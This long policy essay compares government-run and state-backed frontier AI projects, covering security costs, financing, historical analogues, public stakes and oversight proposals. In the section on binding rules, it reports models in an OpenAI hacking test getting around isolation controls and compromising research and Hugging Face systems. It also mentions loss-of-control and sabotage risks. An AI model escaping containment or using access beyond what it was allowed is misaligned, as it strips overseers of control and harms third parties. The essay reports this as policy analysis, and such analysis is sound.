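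The cost of security at SL4 or SL5 is hard to estimate. Nevo's figure of tens of billions is for complete government-owned SL5 sites, so it doesn't separate the cost of security from the cost of a data center. As a rough guess, suppose secure construction added 20 percent to the cost of everything except the computing hardware. That would add $2.8 billion per gigawatt, or about 6 percent of the total cost, and special chips would be extra.

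Slower research could easily cost as much. In 2025, about 60 percent of Anthropic's compute spending went to training. If that share still holds, the company now spends around $24 billion a year on compute for research and training. Security rules that made this work 10 percent less productive would waste $2.4 billion. That is nearly as much as the extra construction in the example, and the company would lose it every year. This doesn't include any sales lost to a faster competitor.

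A government can pay for the buildings, guards and vetting, but it can't give researchers back the time they lose to security rules. If it required every American developer to follow the same rules, the companies could pay for most of the protection themselves, and the government would need to fund only what they can't buy or have no use for, such as spare SL5 capacity for emergencies. But the whole American industry would still be slower than foreign rivals with looser rules, and neither subsidies nor regulation would fully solve this.

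### If investment falls

On October 30, 2026, the companies in the Nasdaq 100 index lost more than $1 trillion in market value, partly because of worries about AI spending and a poor forecast from the chipmaker Intel. Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes the economist Aleksandar Tomic, who warned that heavy borrowing by technology companies could raise the cost of capital for other businesses, and that a downturn in the technology sector could spread through the economy. Some banks still expected AI-related capital spending to reach $1 trillion in 2027.

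Private investment would have to fall very steeply to drop below the level of the old state programs. If the four companies halved their planned investment, they would still invest about $370 billion a year, as much as the peak years of the Manhattan Project and Apollo combined. Microsoft generated almost $183 billion in cash from its operations in its latest fiscal year, so it could pay for a large program without borrowing.

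Developers that depend on other companies' money are more exposed to funding cuts. Nvidia, for example, invests in AI companies that buy its chips or rent data centers full of them. IEEE ComSoc's *Will Nvidia’s Retreat from Circular Financing Deals Curtail the AI CAPEX Infrastructure Spending Frenzy?* describes how a reduction in this financing could force AI developers and cloud companies to delay or cut their plans. Long leases make it harder to cut costs quickly. A developer short of cash would be tempted to cut security because it brings in no revenue, even though the developer's financial trouble would not make a stolen model any less dangerous.

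In those circumstances a government might have to provide money after all, if it thought frontier AI too important to stop. It could at least buy chips and finished data centers at a discount from struggling owners. A government that had already guaranteed the industry's loans would be in a worse position. If Anthropic defaulted, Broadcom could owe up to $29 billion under its agreement, and a government that had made similar guarantees for several developers might have to pay out on all of them at once.

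## Ways a state can run or back an AI project

"Government project" and "public-private partnership" are vague terms until someone specifies who owns the assets, directs the research, pays and controls access. A government can have some of these roles without the others. It can lose billions of dollars by guaranteeing a developer's loans for a project it has no power to direct, or use regulation to block a release without investing anything.

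### Five forms

In a state laboratory, such as the US Naval Research Laboratory, public employees do research at a site the government owns. In a contractor-run laboratory, the government owns the site, pays for it and sets its goals, but a company or university employs the staff and manages the work. Contractors run 16 of the Energy Department's 17 national laboratories, including Los Alamos and Livermore, which design nuclear weapons.

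A state can also order what it wants from a private firm. Lockheed Martin, for example, designs and builds the F-35 fighter to military requirements and can sell it abroad only with the government's permission. A state can instead provide capital through grants, loans or share purchases and leave the company's managers in charge. It can also impose binding security rules on a company, as it does on nuclear plants, even if the company receives no public money.

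| Form | Owns the assets | Directs the research | Pays | Controls access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State laboratory | State | Officials | Taxpayers | State |
| Contractor-run laboratory | State | Contractor, toward goals the state sets | Taxpayers | State |
| State orders | Mostly the company | Company, to the state's specifications | Taxpayers, through contracts | State, for what it ordered |
| State capital | Company | Company | Investors and taxpayers | Company |
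| Binding security rules | Company | Company | Investors and customers | Company, within legal limits |

Access to an AI project covers both who may use the model and who may get near its weights. State laboratories and contractor-run laboratories are government-run projects. Private projects that rely on state orders or state capital are classed as state-backed.

Projects often mix these forms. Lockheed Martin assembles the F-35 in a factory the Air Force owns in Fort Worth, Texas. An AI company could similarly put its own chips in a data center on federal land. Computing hardware accounts for about two thirds of the cost of a large site, so a government that provided only the land would own very little of the project.

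The proposals that started this debate also take different forms. The U.S.-China Commission mainly wanted state orders, the Special Competitive Studies Project proposed an infrastructure bank that would provide state capital, and Nevo's SL5 data centers would resemble contractor-run laboratories.

### The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project was a contractor-run laboratory with an entire industry attached. General Leslie Groves of the Army Corps of Engineers took command in September 1942. The Army acquired the sites, controlled the money and decided who could know what. Contractors did most of the rest:

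- DuPont built and ran the reactors that made plutonium at Hanford, Washington.
- Tennessee Eastman and Union Carbide ran the main uranium enrichment plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee.
- The University of California employed the scientists at Los Alamos, New Mexico, where J. Robert Oppenheimer directed the design of the bomb.

The Army wanted the Los Alamos scientists to become officers. Some of the physicists Oppenheimer was trying to recruit objected, so the scientists stayed civilians. DuPont, which didn't want a reputation for profiting from weapons, took a fee of one dollar on top of its costs.

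The Manhattan Project had cost about $1.9 billion by the end of 1945. Oak Ridge accounted for 63 percent, Hanford for 21 percent and Los Alamos for 4 percent. Spending on frontier AI is similarly uneven, with computing costing much more than researchers. But nobody owned a large enrichment plant in 1942, so the government could build the plants and own them from the start. AI companies already own or lease the data centers and employ the researchers. To copy the Manhattan Project's structure, a government would have to buy out the companies, seize their assets, or build its own sites and hire away the companies' staff.

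In the Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (2025), the economist Sebastien Laye writes that the government planned and coordinated everything in the Manhattan Project and Apollo, and seldom used off-the-shelf components. Today, he writes, most prominent AI researchers work for a handful of private companies, and no federal body coordinates their work.

### Operation Warp Speed

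Laye preferred the model of Operation Warp Speed, which the Trump administration launched in May 2020 to speed up COVID vaccines. The program combined state orders with state capital. Moncef Slaoui, a former pharmaceutical executive, was its chief adviser, and General Gustave Perna ran operations. The vaccine companies kept their laboratories, factories and patents.

The government gave each company different terms. It promised Pfizer $1.95 billion for 100 million doses, payable only if regulators authorized the vaccine and Pfizer delivered it. Pfizer took no federal money for development, while Moderna received up to $955 million for development and a separate order of about $1.5 billion for its first 100 million doses. The government backed several vaccines at once and paid for production before the trials had finished, accepting that some of the money would be wasted. The first vaccine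 was authorized that December, less than seven months after the launch.

Laye wanted the government to do the same for "AIR-10", an AI researcher that could compress ten years of progress into one. The government would define the goal, set benchmarks, fund a few ambitious projects, coordinate computing power and protect the work from foreign spies. Laye was certain this would produce AIR-10 within a year, but gave no evidence for that timeline.

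The vaccine program depended on two conditions that AI research only partly meets. The government knew what it was buying because regulators already had a procedure for deciding whether a vaccine was safe and effective, but there is no equally accepted test for an automated researcher. Guaranteed purchases also helped because vaccine makers risked building factories for a product that failed. Leading AI companies have less need for such guarantees because they already have paying customers and willing lenders.

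This model may suit security better than research. A government could promise to rent capacity at any privately built SL5 site, but pay only after the NSA's hackers had tried to steal a test file and failed. Like Pfizer, the builder would bear the risk of failure. The test would be much less conclusive than a vaccine trial, though, because a different team with more time might still get in.

Laye also drew on an IAPS workshop where six professional forecasters and five AI policy experts considered the government's role in developing AIR-10. Laye reports that they were very skeptical that the government could manage such a project directly, but saw a clear need for the government to act as a security partner. Laye concluded that the workshop "confirmed" that a second Manhattan Project was not feasible. That conclusion is too strong, because the workshop is evidence only of what 11 people expected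 in 2025.

### What the American government is building

The Genesis Mission, which Trump created by executive order in November 2025, is the federal program that sounds most like a Manhattan Project for AI. Trump told the Energy Department to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers, scientific data and automated experiments in one platform, where researchers are to train scientific models and build AI agents that test hypotheses. The order gave the department until August 2026 to demonstrate a first version on at least one scientific problem.

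Genesis relies on contractor-run laboratories, with the Energy Department in charge and companies supplying chips and models. In December 2025, the department announced more than $320 million for Genesis and agreements with 24 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Under its 2026 compute budget, OpenAI would spend $320 million in a little over two days. The $320 million leaves out the laboratories' existing staff and machines, so it understates what Genesis can draw on.

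The laboratories are getting more powerful computers. In October 2025, the department announced Solstice, a machine with 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. If each Blackwell chip equals about 2.5 H100s, Solstice will have less than a quarter of Colossus 2's computing power. That would be enough to train a large model, but Genesis is meant for scientific discovery, and its order doesn't call for a general model to compete with Claude or GPT.

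A national laboratory can also host a frontier model that a company trained. In January 2025, OpenAI agreed to install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, for scientists at the three nuclear weapons laboratories. The government controls access to that copy, but OpenAI still decides what to build next.

The Energy Department is also offering land. In July 2025, it chose four sites for private AI data centers: Oak Ridge, Idaho National Laboratory, Savannah River in South Carolina, and a former uranium enrichment plant at Paducah, Kentucky. Under the plan, developers pay for the buildings, chips and power supply. They could train frontier models there, but being on federal land does not by itself bring a site to SL5. The department would have to write security requirements into the leases.

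Stargate is a private venture, though it is often mistaken for a government project because Trump announced it at the White House in January 2025. It planned to invest $500 billion over four years in data centers for OpenAI, with SoftBank responsible for the finances and OpenAI for operations. By September 2025, the planned sites totaled nearly seven gigawatts, and OpenAI had begun some training at the first one, in Abilene, Texas. The federal government put no money into the venture, but a foreign state did, through MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company that was one of the four initial shareholders.

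### China, Europe and the United Arab Emirates

China's leading AI developers don't closely fit Laye's description of the AI race as one between Silicon Valley's private companies and a Chinese government that directly oversees research. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, and Alibaba is a public company with private shareholders. Zhipu has raised money from several city governments, including more than a billion yuan from investors in Hangzhou in 2025, but its own managers run its research. State-owned China Telecom also trains large models, though it isn't among the country's leading developers.

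The Chinese state mostly provides capital and sets rules. A national AI fund set up in January 2025 has 60 billion yuan (about $8 billion) to invest across the industry, which is less than a quarter of the cost of Colossus 2. A separate fund for the chip industry has 344 billion yuan. Since 2023, companies have also had to pass a security assessment before offering many AI services to the Chinese public. The rules deal largely with content, but they let officials block releases, a power American officials lack under ordinary law. The party also has informal influence that doesn't depend on ownership. In 2025, Chinese authorities reportedly advised leading AI researchers not to travel to the United States.

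The European Union is using state capital to build computing capacity. In February 2025, the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for four or five "AI gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips. If the sites used Blackwell chips and matched Colossus 2's cost per chip for hardware and buildings, five of them would cost about $40 billion, so the fund would cover a little over half. The Commission proposed that the EU pay up to 17 percent of a site's capital costs and member states at least match that, with private investors covering the rest.

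By June 2025, the Commission had received 76 expressions of interest for 60 sites. The formal competition was due to open in late 2025 but was delayed until 2026. The gigafactories are supposed to be able to train very large models, but the consortia that run them will mainly provide computing power. Europe would still need a developer with the staff and money to use a whole site for months.

The United Arab Emirates has tried several of these forms at once. The Technology Innovation Institute, a state laboratory in Abu Dhabi, trains the Falcon models. Its 2023 model, Falcon 180B, had 180 billion weights and was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per weight per token, which gives 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations for Falcon 180B, about a fifth of the total for GPT-4. The institute has since concentrated on smaller models.

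The Emirates depend on American companies for larger systems. G42, an Abu Dhabi company chaired by the country's national security adviser, is building a five-gigawatt campus for AI data centers. OpenAI and Oracle are to operate one gigawatt of it, known as Stargate UAE. At American prices, the full campus would cost about $220 billion. In November 2025, the United States approved the sale of up to 35,000 Blackwell chips to G42. Those chips would provide only about as much computing power as Huawei's site in Horinger. The Emirati state can own the campus and pay for much of it, but Washington decides how many chips the Emirates get, and OpenAI develops the frontier models.

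| Program | Closest form | Money | Who decides | Trains frontier models? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genesis Mission | Contractor-run laboratories | Over $320 million announced in 2025 | Energy Department | No, it trains scientific models |
| Federal data center sites | Private firms on state land | Federal land, private construction money | Developers, under federal leases | Tenants could |
| Stargate | Private venture with a foreign state investor | $500 billion planned, none of it federal | OpenAI and its partners | Yes |
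| China's funds and companies | State capital and binding rules | 60 billion yuan in the national AI fund | Companies, under state supervision | Yes, the companies do |
| EU gigafactories | State capital | €20 billion planned | Private consortia with public partners | That is the aim |
| UAE program | State laboratory and state capital | About $220 billion for the campus, at US prices | Emirati officials, G42 and American partners | Falcon is well below the frontier |

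In all six cases, the developers closest to the frontier are companies. The state bodies train smaller or more specialized models, or they provide the infrastructure. None of these programs has given a state laboratory a frontier developer's budget, so they don't show whether a government could train a frontier model.

### The debate over public shares

In 2026, American politicians discussed a form of state ownership that has little to do with security. In early June, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the government take a 50 percent stake in companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Within days, Trump confirmed that officials were considering a government stake. He described a concept in which the public "essentially becomes a partner with the companies" (Deutscher, 2026, *US government could take stakes in major AI companies*), and added that he and Sanders were not that far apart on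 economics.

According to the press reports that Deutscher summarizes, White House officials had been discussing the idea with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for more than a year. OpenAI would donate shares to an investment fund, which could pay dividends to American households. The company had proposed a similar "Public Wealth Fund" in April.

The Financial Times later reported that Altman had discussed giving the government 5 percent of OpenAI. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026), a source told Reuters in July that Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a stake.

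In an interview with TIME on September 28, Trump said he would not nationalize the frontier companies. Asked why the government didn't take shares in them as it had in the chipmaker Intel, he answered, "I might. Maybe I could do that." *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) also reports his claim that the government had made about $60 billion from its Intel stake. In the same interview, he repeated his opposition to AI regulation, saying it could put companies out of business.

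The administration has also taken stakes in other technology companies. In May 2026, the Commerce Department agreed to give $2 billion in grants to nine quantum computing and chip companies in return for shares.

### Why a small stake brings neither control nor security

A stake can bring in revenue, though 5 percent would make little difference to a household. A 5 percent stake in a company worth $1 trillion would be worth $50 billion, or about $385 for each of roughly 130 million American households. The government could pay that out only once, by selling the shares. If it kept them and the company paid $40 billion a year in dividends, each household would get about $15 a year. Sanders's 50 percent stake would bring in ten times as much.

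Donating shares doesn't raise money for a company. An investor who buys new shares gives the company cash to spend on chips or guards, but when OpenAI gives shares away, it receives no cash and its other shareholders own a smaller percentage of the company. Such a gift therefore doesn't address premise 4, although it might earn OpenAI goodwill in Washington.

A 5 percent stake in a company wouldn't give the government control of it. After OpenAI's reorganization in October 2025, for example, even Microsoft's stake of about 27 percent didn't let it choose the board. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation held about 26 percent and had the right to appoint and remove the directors.

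In August 2025, the U.S. government took about 10 percent of Intel for $8.9 billion, mostly grants it had already awarded but not yet paid. The stake gives the government less say than its size suggests, because the government agreed to take no seat on the board and to vote with the board on most matters.

A government can ask directly for control over certain company decisions. When Japan's Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel in June 2025, the U.S. administration demanded a "golden share", which pays no dividends but lets the president veto decisions such as moving the headquarters or shifting production abroad. A golden share in an AI company could let the government veto a sale to foreign owners, the export of model weights or a move to a less secure data center. The government would gain control over those decisions but no revenue, the reverse of what OpenAI reportedly offered.

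Even a large government stake would not by itself make a company more secure. Shareholders normally can't inspect servers, read employees' security files or send hackers to test the defenses. With half the votes, the government could press the board to spend more on security, but the company would still need vetting, intelligence and technology from the agencies that have them. It can get that help without the government owning any shares.

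Ownership could also make the government a less careful regulator. If officials ordered a company to keep its best model offline until it reached SL4, they would reduce the value of the public's shares. That order might be harder to give if households expected a yearly AI dividend.

### Rules that companies would have to follow

A state can impose binding rules on an AI project without owning a stake in it, but most federal oversight of frontier models in the United States is still voluntary. In August 2026, weeks after AI agents had breached several companies, the White House finished a framework for testing models' hacking abilities. Developers can choose whether to take part (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). The June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was compulsory, but it relied on disputed export powers and didn't set a standard for anyone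 else.

Members of Congress have proposed several powers to compel AI developers. One bill, introduced in 2025, would cover any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about five times the figure for GPT-4. Its developer would have to give the Energy Department code, training data and even weights on request, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. This could help officials understand a model's dangers. But every copy of the weights that left the company would also have to be defended, so it would be safer for officials to examine the model at the developer's site.

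Other bills cover emergencies and releases. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a measure sponsored by Representative Ted Lieu that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would let Washington block unsafe models and would override state AI laws. Neither power would do much against theft, because shutting down a company's copy of a model does not affect a stolen copy, and a thief can take the weights before the company applies to release them.

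OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* addresses security more directly, calling on governments to require developers, the services that run models, and their users to secure the systems they control. The argument rests partly on OpenAI's own failure during an internal test of hacking abilities. Its models got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of its research infrastructure, as well as systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A general duty to secure systems does not specify whether a developer has to stop only criminals or also a state's top-priority operation.

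### Examiners inside the companies

Some proposals would send government staff to check the companies' protections in person. *Governing Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would have the federal government set binding safety standards for each developer's own framework and send examiners to check compliance. Accredited private verifiers could help later, once a market for them exists that can resist capture by the companies they inspect.

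*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned proposal from November, would go further and station examiners at the companies permanently. Its other two parts are a hazard scale for models and liability for defense contractors.

NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories, and the defense, intelligence and health agencies would draw up the hazard scale together. They would have six months to publish it and a plan for putting it into practice. The scale would follow the example of the Energy Department's categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Each level would reflect an AI model's potential to help with weapons of mass destruction, carry out cyberattacks or escape human control, and would have its own required safeguards.

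No American law specifies which models need which of RAND's security levels. A hazard scale could fill that gap by requiring SL4 for one class of model and SL2 for another, much as Google DeepMind has voluntarily recommended. But the three dangers on the proposed scale don't include a model's value to a rival. A rival state might most want to steal a model that greatly speeds up AI research, even if the model is poor at biology and hacking, so the agencies would need to count that ability as a hazard too.

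Federal examiners would work inside the companies that develop the most advanced models, with full access to buildings and models. During development, they would check whether safeguards matched each model's risk and protected it from theft and misuse. Federal regulators already keep examiners at large banks, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at power plants, and the Pentagon keeps staff in weapons factories to oversee production.

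Resident examiners, who would work in the company's building, would have the access to internal systems that Anthropic says RAND's reviewers lacked. They could see how the controls work in practice and might notice a problem like the filter that Anthropic left switched off for 11 months.

Examiners who find a problem also need a way to get it fixed. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, the Federal Reserve concluded that its supervisors had identified weaknesses at the bank but hadn't done enough to make it correct them quickly. The AI framework makes examiners responsible for identifying and addressing risks, but doesn't specify whether they could stop a training run, delay a release or order a company to move its weights. It also limits them to national security and keeps them out of business decisions. The two would be hard to separate, because delaying a product until its weights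 are safe is both a national security measure and a business decision.

The examiners would become targets, because someone with full access to several frontier companies would be more valuable to a foreign intelligence service than almost any single employee. Examiners would need the same vetting and two-person rules as the companies' own staff, and most of their work wouldn't require the ability to copy weights.

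The liability rules apply to AI for high-risk military and intelligence work. Under a 1988 Supreme Court decision, makers of military equipment generally aren't liable for design defects if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the maker disclosed the dangers it knew about. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* objects that such protections can shield AI companies from liability even for risks they should have anticipated. Yet its remedy covers only companies that knowingly conceal serious risks, recklessly ignore warning signs or misrepresent their systems, so a company that was merely careless could still escape liability.

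Any of these rules would be hard to pass while Trump is president, because he opposes regulation and Congress would need a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override a veto. But Senate Democrats were debating in late November how to establish guardrails quickly in the next Congress, and one senator proposed a select committee on AI, according to the Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026).

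## Should a government run the project itself?

A government can protect and finance an AI company while the company's managers decide what to build. People who want officials to make those decisions therefore need further arguments, and they mainly offer three: one project is easier to defend than several, competing companies have to hurry even when caution would be wiser, and decisions this important should belong to people whom voters can remove.

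Supporters of government control have very different politics. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner describes himself as a believer in the private sector who changed his mind about AI after joining an AI company. The journalist Spencer Ackerman, writing from the left in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), calls AI a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of oligarchs and wants the public to take the companies without paying for them.

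### One project to defend, or one to attack

A thief needs only one developer to fail. If each of five companies has an independent 80 percent chance of keeping its weights secure, the chance that all five do is only 33 percent. A single project would be more likely to prevent a theft, even if it drew such determined attacks that its chance fell to 50 percent. Its security staff would also have one set of software to check instead of five.

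Sabotage, unlike theft, is harder when there are several developers, because a rival who wants to halt American AI has to disable all the leading ones. Suppose each of the five has a 20 percent chance of suffering a crippling attack. If the attacks are independent, the chance that all five are crippled is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. For a single project with the same defenses, it is 1 in 5. In practice, developers share chip suppliers and cloud providers, so one attack might hit several of them, and a single project could spread its work over several sites. Still, merging the developers would generally make theft harder but sabotage easier.

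*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research organization Forethought, compares the two arrangements. It points out that some weaknesses grow with the number of projects and others with the number of employees and buildings, so a merged project much larger than the companies it replaced could be harder to protect. It might also provoke serious attacks earlier, before its defenses were ready. Forethought thinks a merger would do more to keep weights from weaker attackers than from China, which has great resources and would try harder. Harris and Harris, who favor a national project, also warn that securing one wouldn't be easy.

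Even where this argument works, the government could simply let the leading developers merge into one company and leave that company's managers in charge.

### Whether officials would be more careful than companies

A country that is ahead of its rivals can give up part of its lead to improve safety. Aschenbrenner gives the example of delaying a training run by three months because nobody can tell any longer whether the models behave as intended. A company that waits alone may lose customers to competitors that don't. Aschenbrenner doubts that regulation could solve this. Once AI does most AI research, the situation may change every week, and he thinks managing it will be more like fighting a war than setting safety standards. But he isn't confident that a government project would be competent.

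A merger could lengthen the American lead. Berg and Ho estimate that pooling the companies' chips would bring the largest project forward by about a year. Suppose the United States is six months ahead of China and pooling adds 12 months. The project could then pause for a year and still be six months ahead. However, Forethought warns that China might respond by merging its own projects. If China also gained 12 months, the American lead would shrink back to six months, and both countries would reach dangerous capabilities sooner.

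Competition between companies does not always reward haste. Companies look for flaws in each other's models and publish safety research to seem more responsible. Regulation could also restrain the worst of the racing. Teams inside a merged project might still race each other. And if the government had justified the merger as a way to beat China, stopping would be politically harder when it mattered most.

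The Manhattan Project is evidence for both sides. Some of its scientists feared that the first atomic device might ignite the atmosphere, and the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk at three in a million. The test went ahead only because calculations put the risk below that. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) fear that officials in an AI race would accept a risk of 10 percent or more of losing control rather than fall behind. The Manhattan Project scientists had joined to beat Nazi Germany to the bomb, but an essay on the progressive news site Common Dreams points out that they kept working after the German threat had largely subsided, while wartime secrecy suppressed their dissent.

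### Making a government project safer

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether to centralize AI development, but warns that a project without enough caution and security may do more damage to national security than the status quo. Hastings-Woodhouse interviewed experts in AI safety and governance, and recommends safeguards that would help a project notice danger and stop:

- Technical staff would report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, whenever they scaled up training by a set amount, and whenever a model showed one of a list of dangerous abilities.
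- Urgent warnings would have their own channel. The model is an American intelligence system that cut the time for critical messages to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one in its first year.
- Both staff and leaders could trigger an emergency pause. Staff who objected to a decision could have a representative argue their case, so that they stayed anonymous.
- A board of technical experts would have legal power to reject new training runs or wider permissions for AI systems.
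- Specialized teams would estimate the chance of catastrophe, plan for crises such as stolen weights or an internal power grab, and develop ways to verify an international agreement.

Hastings-Woodhouse also wants the project to stay willing to give up building AGI quickly if it can't do so safely.

Congress could impose most of these safeguards on private companies, including the board's veto. One clear advantage of a government project is that a single board would cover all frontier development in the country, and no domestic competitor could continue during a pause. But the government would also be regulating itself, as the United States did with nuclear power. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated the industry until Congress separated the two jobs in 1974.

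### Who should command the strongest AI

Aschenbrenner trusts the government with superintelligence because constitutions, courts and officers who refuse illegal orders have restrained governments for centuries. He writes that the special governance structures of AI companies, by contrast, collapsed the first time anyone tested them. He probably meant November 2023, when OpenAI's nonprofit board fired Sam Altman and took him back within days.

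Aschenbrenner also notes that a chief executive with superintelligence could overthrow the government without help from employees, since AI would have replaced most of them. This weakens his case for the state as well, because an officer's refusal to obey matters only if the president needs the officer. Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) warns that AGI could make coups easier by automating intelligence analysis, propaganda, policing and military work.

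Forethought thinks that a single project would concentrate power in several ways. With no competitors, there would be fewer outsiders with the skill and motive to expose wrongdoing, such as developers secretly training a model to be loyal to one person. Companies with competitors have to keep selling good models to survive, but a single project would have little reason to sell its best ones, so everyone else would have weaker AI. The project would also be closer to the White House, because a president can work with one project more easily than with five. A law could require the project to share its models and submit to checks, but the government could later drop those rules.

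Forethought's best guess is that centralizing would be harmful on balance because of this concentration of power, but it calls its analysis a rough research note and the answer very uncertain. It also puts the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 percent, so people who think the chance is much higher might reasonably accept more concentration of power in exchange for more control. Even *AI centralization and the one ring*, a deliberately one-sided essay on the dangers of a single leading project, concedes that high safety standards may be harder to maintain with many developers.

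The nuclear chain of command is a less reassuring model than Aschenbrenner suggests, because an American president can order a nuclear launch alone. Gibbons reports that members of Congress have proposed limiting that power, that most Americans are uncomfortable with it, and that some other nuclear-armed countries require more than one person to decide. Gibbons thinks the comparison with AI is useful because it draws attention to the danger of giving one person so much responsibility. That danger exists whether the person is a chief executive or a president.

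Secrecy makes accountability harder. Only a handful of congressional leaders knew about the Manhattan Project, and Harry Truman, the vice president, learned of it only after Roosevelt's death. To avoid repeating this, Aschenbrenner suggests that the Senate should confirm the project's key officials. Still, voters are supposed to control the project, and they can know less about it when it keeps its secrets well.

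An independent company can also resist the government. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* opens with the Pentagon's confrontation with Anthropic in early 2026 over military uses of AI. A state laboratory could hardly have had that dispute in public. Supporters of government control can reply that a private company shouldn't be able to overrule an elected government on military matters.

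### What the left wants from public ownership

Ackerman sees this as a question of sovereignty, of whether the people or a few owners control the technology. But he also objects that AI companies are embedding themselves in what he calls the "Security State", so he would presumably not be satisfied if an intelligence agency took them over.

The security specialist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders have a more detailed plan for what to do if OpenAI and Anthropic fail financially. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) proposes splitting each company in two. The part that develops models would become something like a national laboratory under congressional oversight. The data centers would become public utilities with local or regional owners and regulated prices. Schneier and Sanders point out that Switzerland,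 Spain and Singapore already run public AI laboratories.

Under this plan, the most important models could become open and transparent, and the laboratories would favor scientific cooperation over competition. Aschenbrenner instead wants researchers in a guarded building under constant monitoring. Both proposals would put the government in charge, but a project can't publish how its best model works and also keep that knowledge from China. Several readers of Schneier's blog objected that they didn't trust the current administration to run AI for the public good.

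A government takeover also faces legal obstacles. Ackerman wants to use the Defense Production Act to take over the companies. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks the act might let a president compel companies to accept contracts and direct most of the chips to one project, which would effectively ban frontier training elsewhere. It is disputed whether a president could do this without support from Congress or the courts. In 1952, during the Korean War, the Supreme Court stopped Truman from seizing steel mills because Congress had not authorized it.

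Confiscation without payment is even less likely to be upheld in court, because the Constitution requires fair compensation when the government takes private property. If OpenAI and Anthropic were worth $1 trillion each, compensation would total $2 trillion, about twice the annual defense budget. Schneier and Sanders's proposal would avoid most of this expense by waiting for a collapse, but a collapse may never happen, and a government that thought security was urgent couldn't wait for one.

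### How rivals might respond

AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI, think a Manhattan Project for superintelligence would provoke the attacks it was meant to survive. In their scenario, the government sends chips and top researchers to a compound in the desert. Satellites could easily spot the site, and nobody can currently defend an above-ground data center against hypersonic missiles. China would fear the project whether it succeeded or failed, because an American superintelligence could dominate China, and one that escaped control could endanger everyone.

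Hendrycks and colleagues therefore expect China to sabotage the project before it is finished. Spies would first identify targets. Insiders or hackers might then quietly corrupt the training data or degrade the training run. If that failed, China could openly launch cyberattacks on the cooling or power systems, and as a last resort it could bomb the buildings. The United States could do the same to a Chinese project. Hendrycks and colleagues call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They doubt that moving the project underground would help much. Construction would take three to five times as long, the total cost could reach several hundred billion dollars, and insiders and hackers could still get in.

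Most of this applies equally to private projects. A company's data center is just as easy to see from space, and Hendrycks and colleagues themselves describe several corporate efforts as "AI Manhattan Projects" already under way. If an American company came close to superintelligence, China would have much the same reason to attack it. But a declared national race makes the government's intentions clear and gives Beijing less reason to wait. The objection is therefore stronger against a project that openly seeks dominance, as the U.S.-China Commission's race to AGI might appear to do, than against one that mainly protects existing research. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* also calls the hope of a permanent advantage over other countries a mirage.

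The prediction of sabotage also rests on the assumption that security agencies will soon play a leading role in AI, as Leicht points out in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*. If each government prepares for the other to militarize AI, both may end up doing so.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) compares a US national project with three other paths. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to be able to halt AI development worldwide. In their ratings, "lock-in" means that harmful conditions, such as a global dictatorship, become permanent.

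| Path | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Private development with light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Mutual threats of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| International halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |

By these ratings, replacing private development with a national project would reduce misuse, since fewer people could get hold of dangerous models. It would increase the risks of war and lock-in, and the risk of losing control would stay high. The ratings are the judgments of two people who favor a halt. They also apply to a national project that tries to control AI development everywhere, so a more modest project might carry less risk of war.

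### Whether the work would slow down

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute argues that competition is how people find out which ideas work, and that if the government owned the developers, officials would have to decide which firms to support and which technical approaches to pursue. He thinks this would also happen under "soft" nationalization, in which the government only takes shares or a cut of the profits. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, also warned against nationalization and called Sanders's plan for a 50 percent stake a "stupidity tax" (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*).

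A merger would lose fewer ideas if the companies already had similar ones. Schneier and Sanders think the best models are so similar that they are basically commodities, and that companies waste resources on competing training runs. If so, one project could save a lot of money without losing much variety. But models that perform alike today may use different methods, and nobody knows which methods will matter next.

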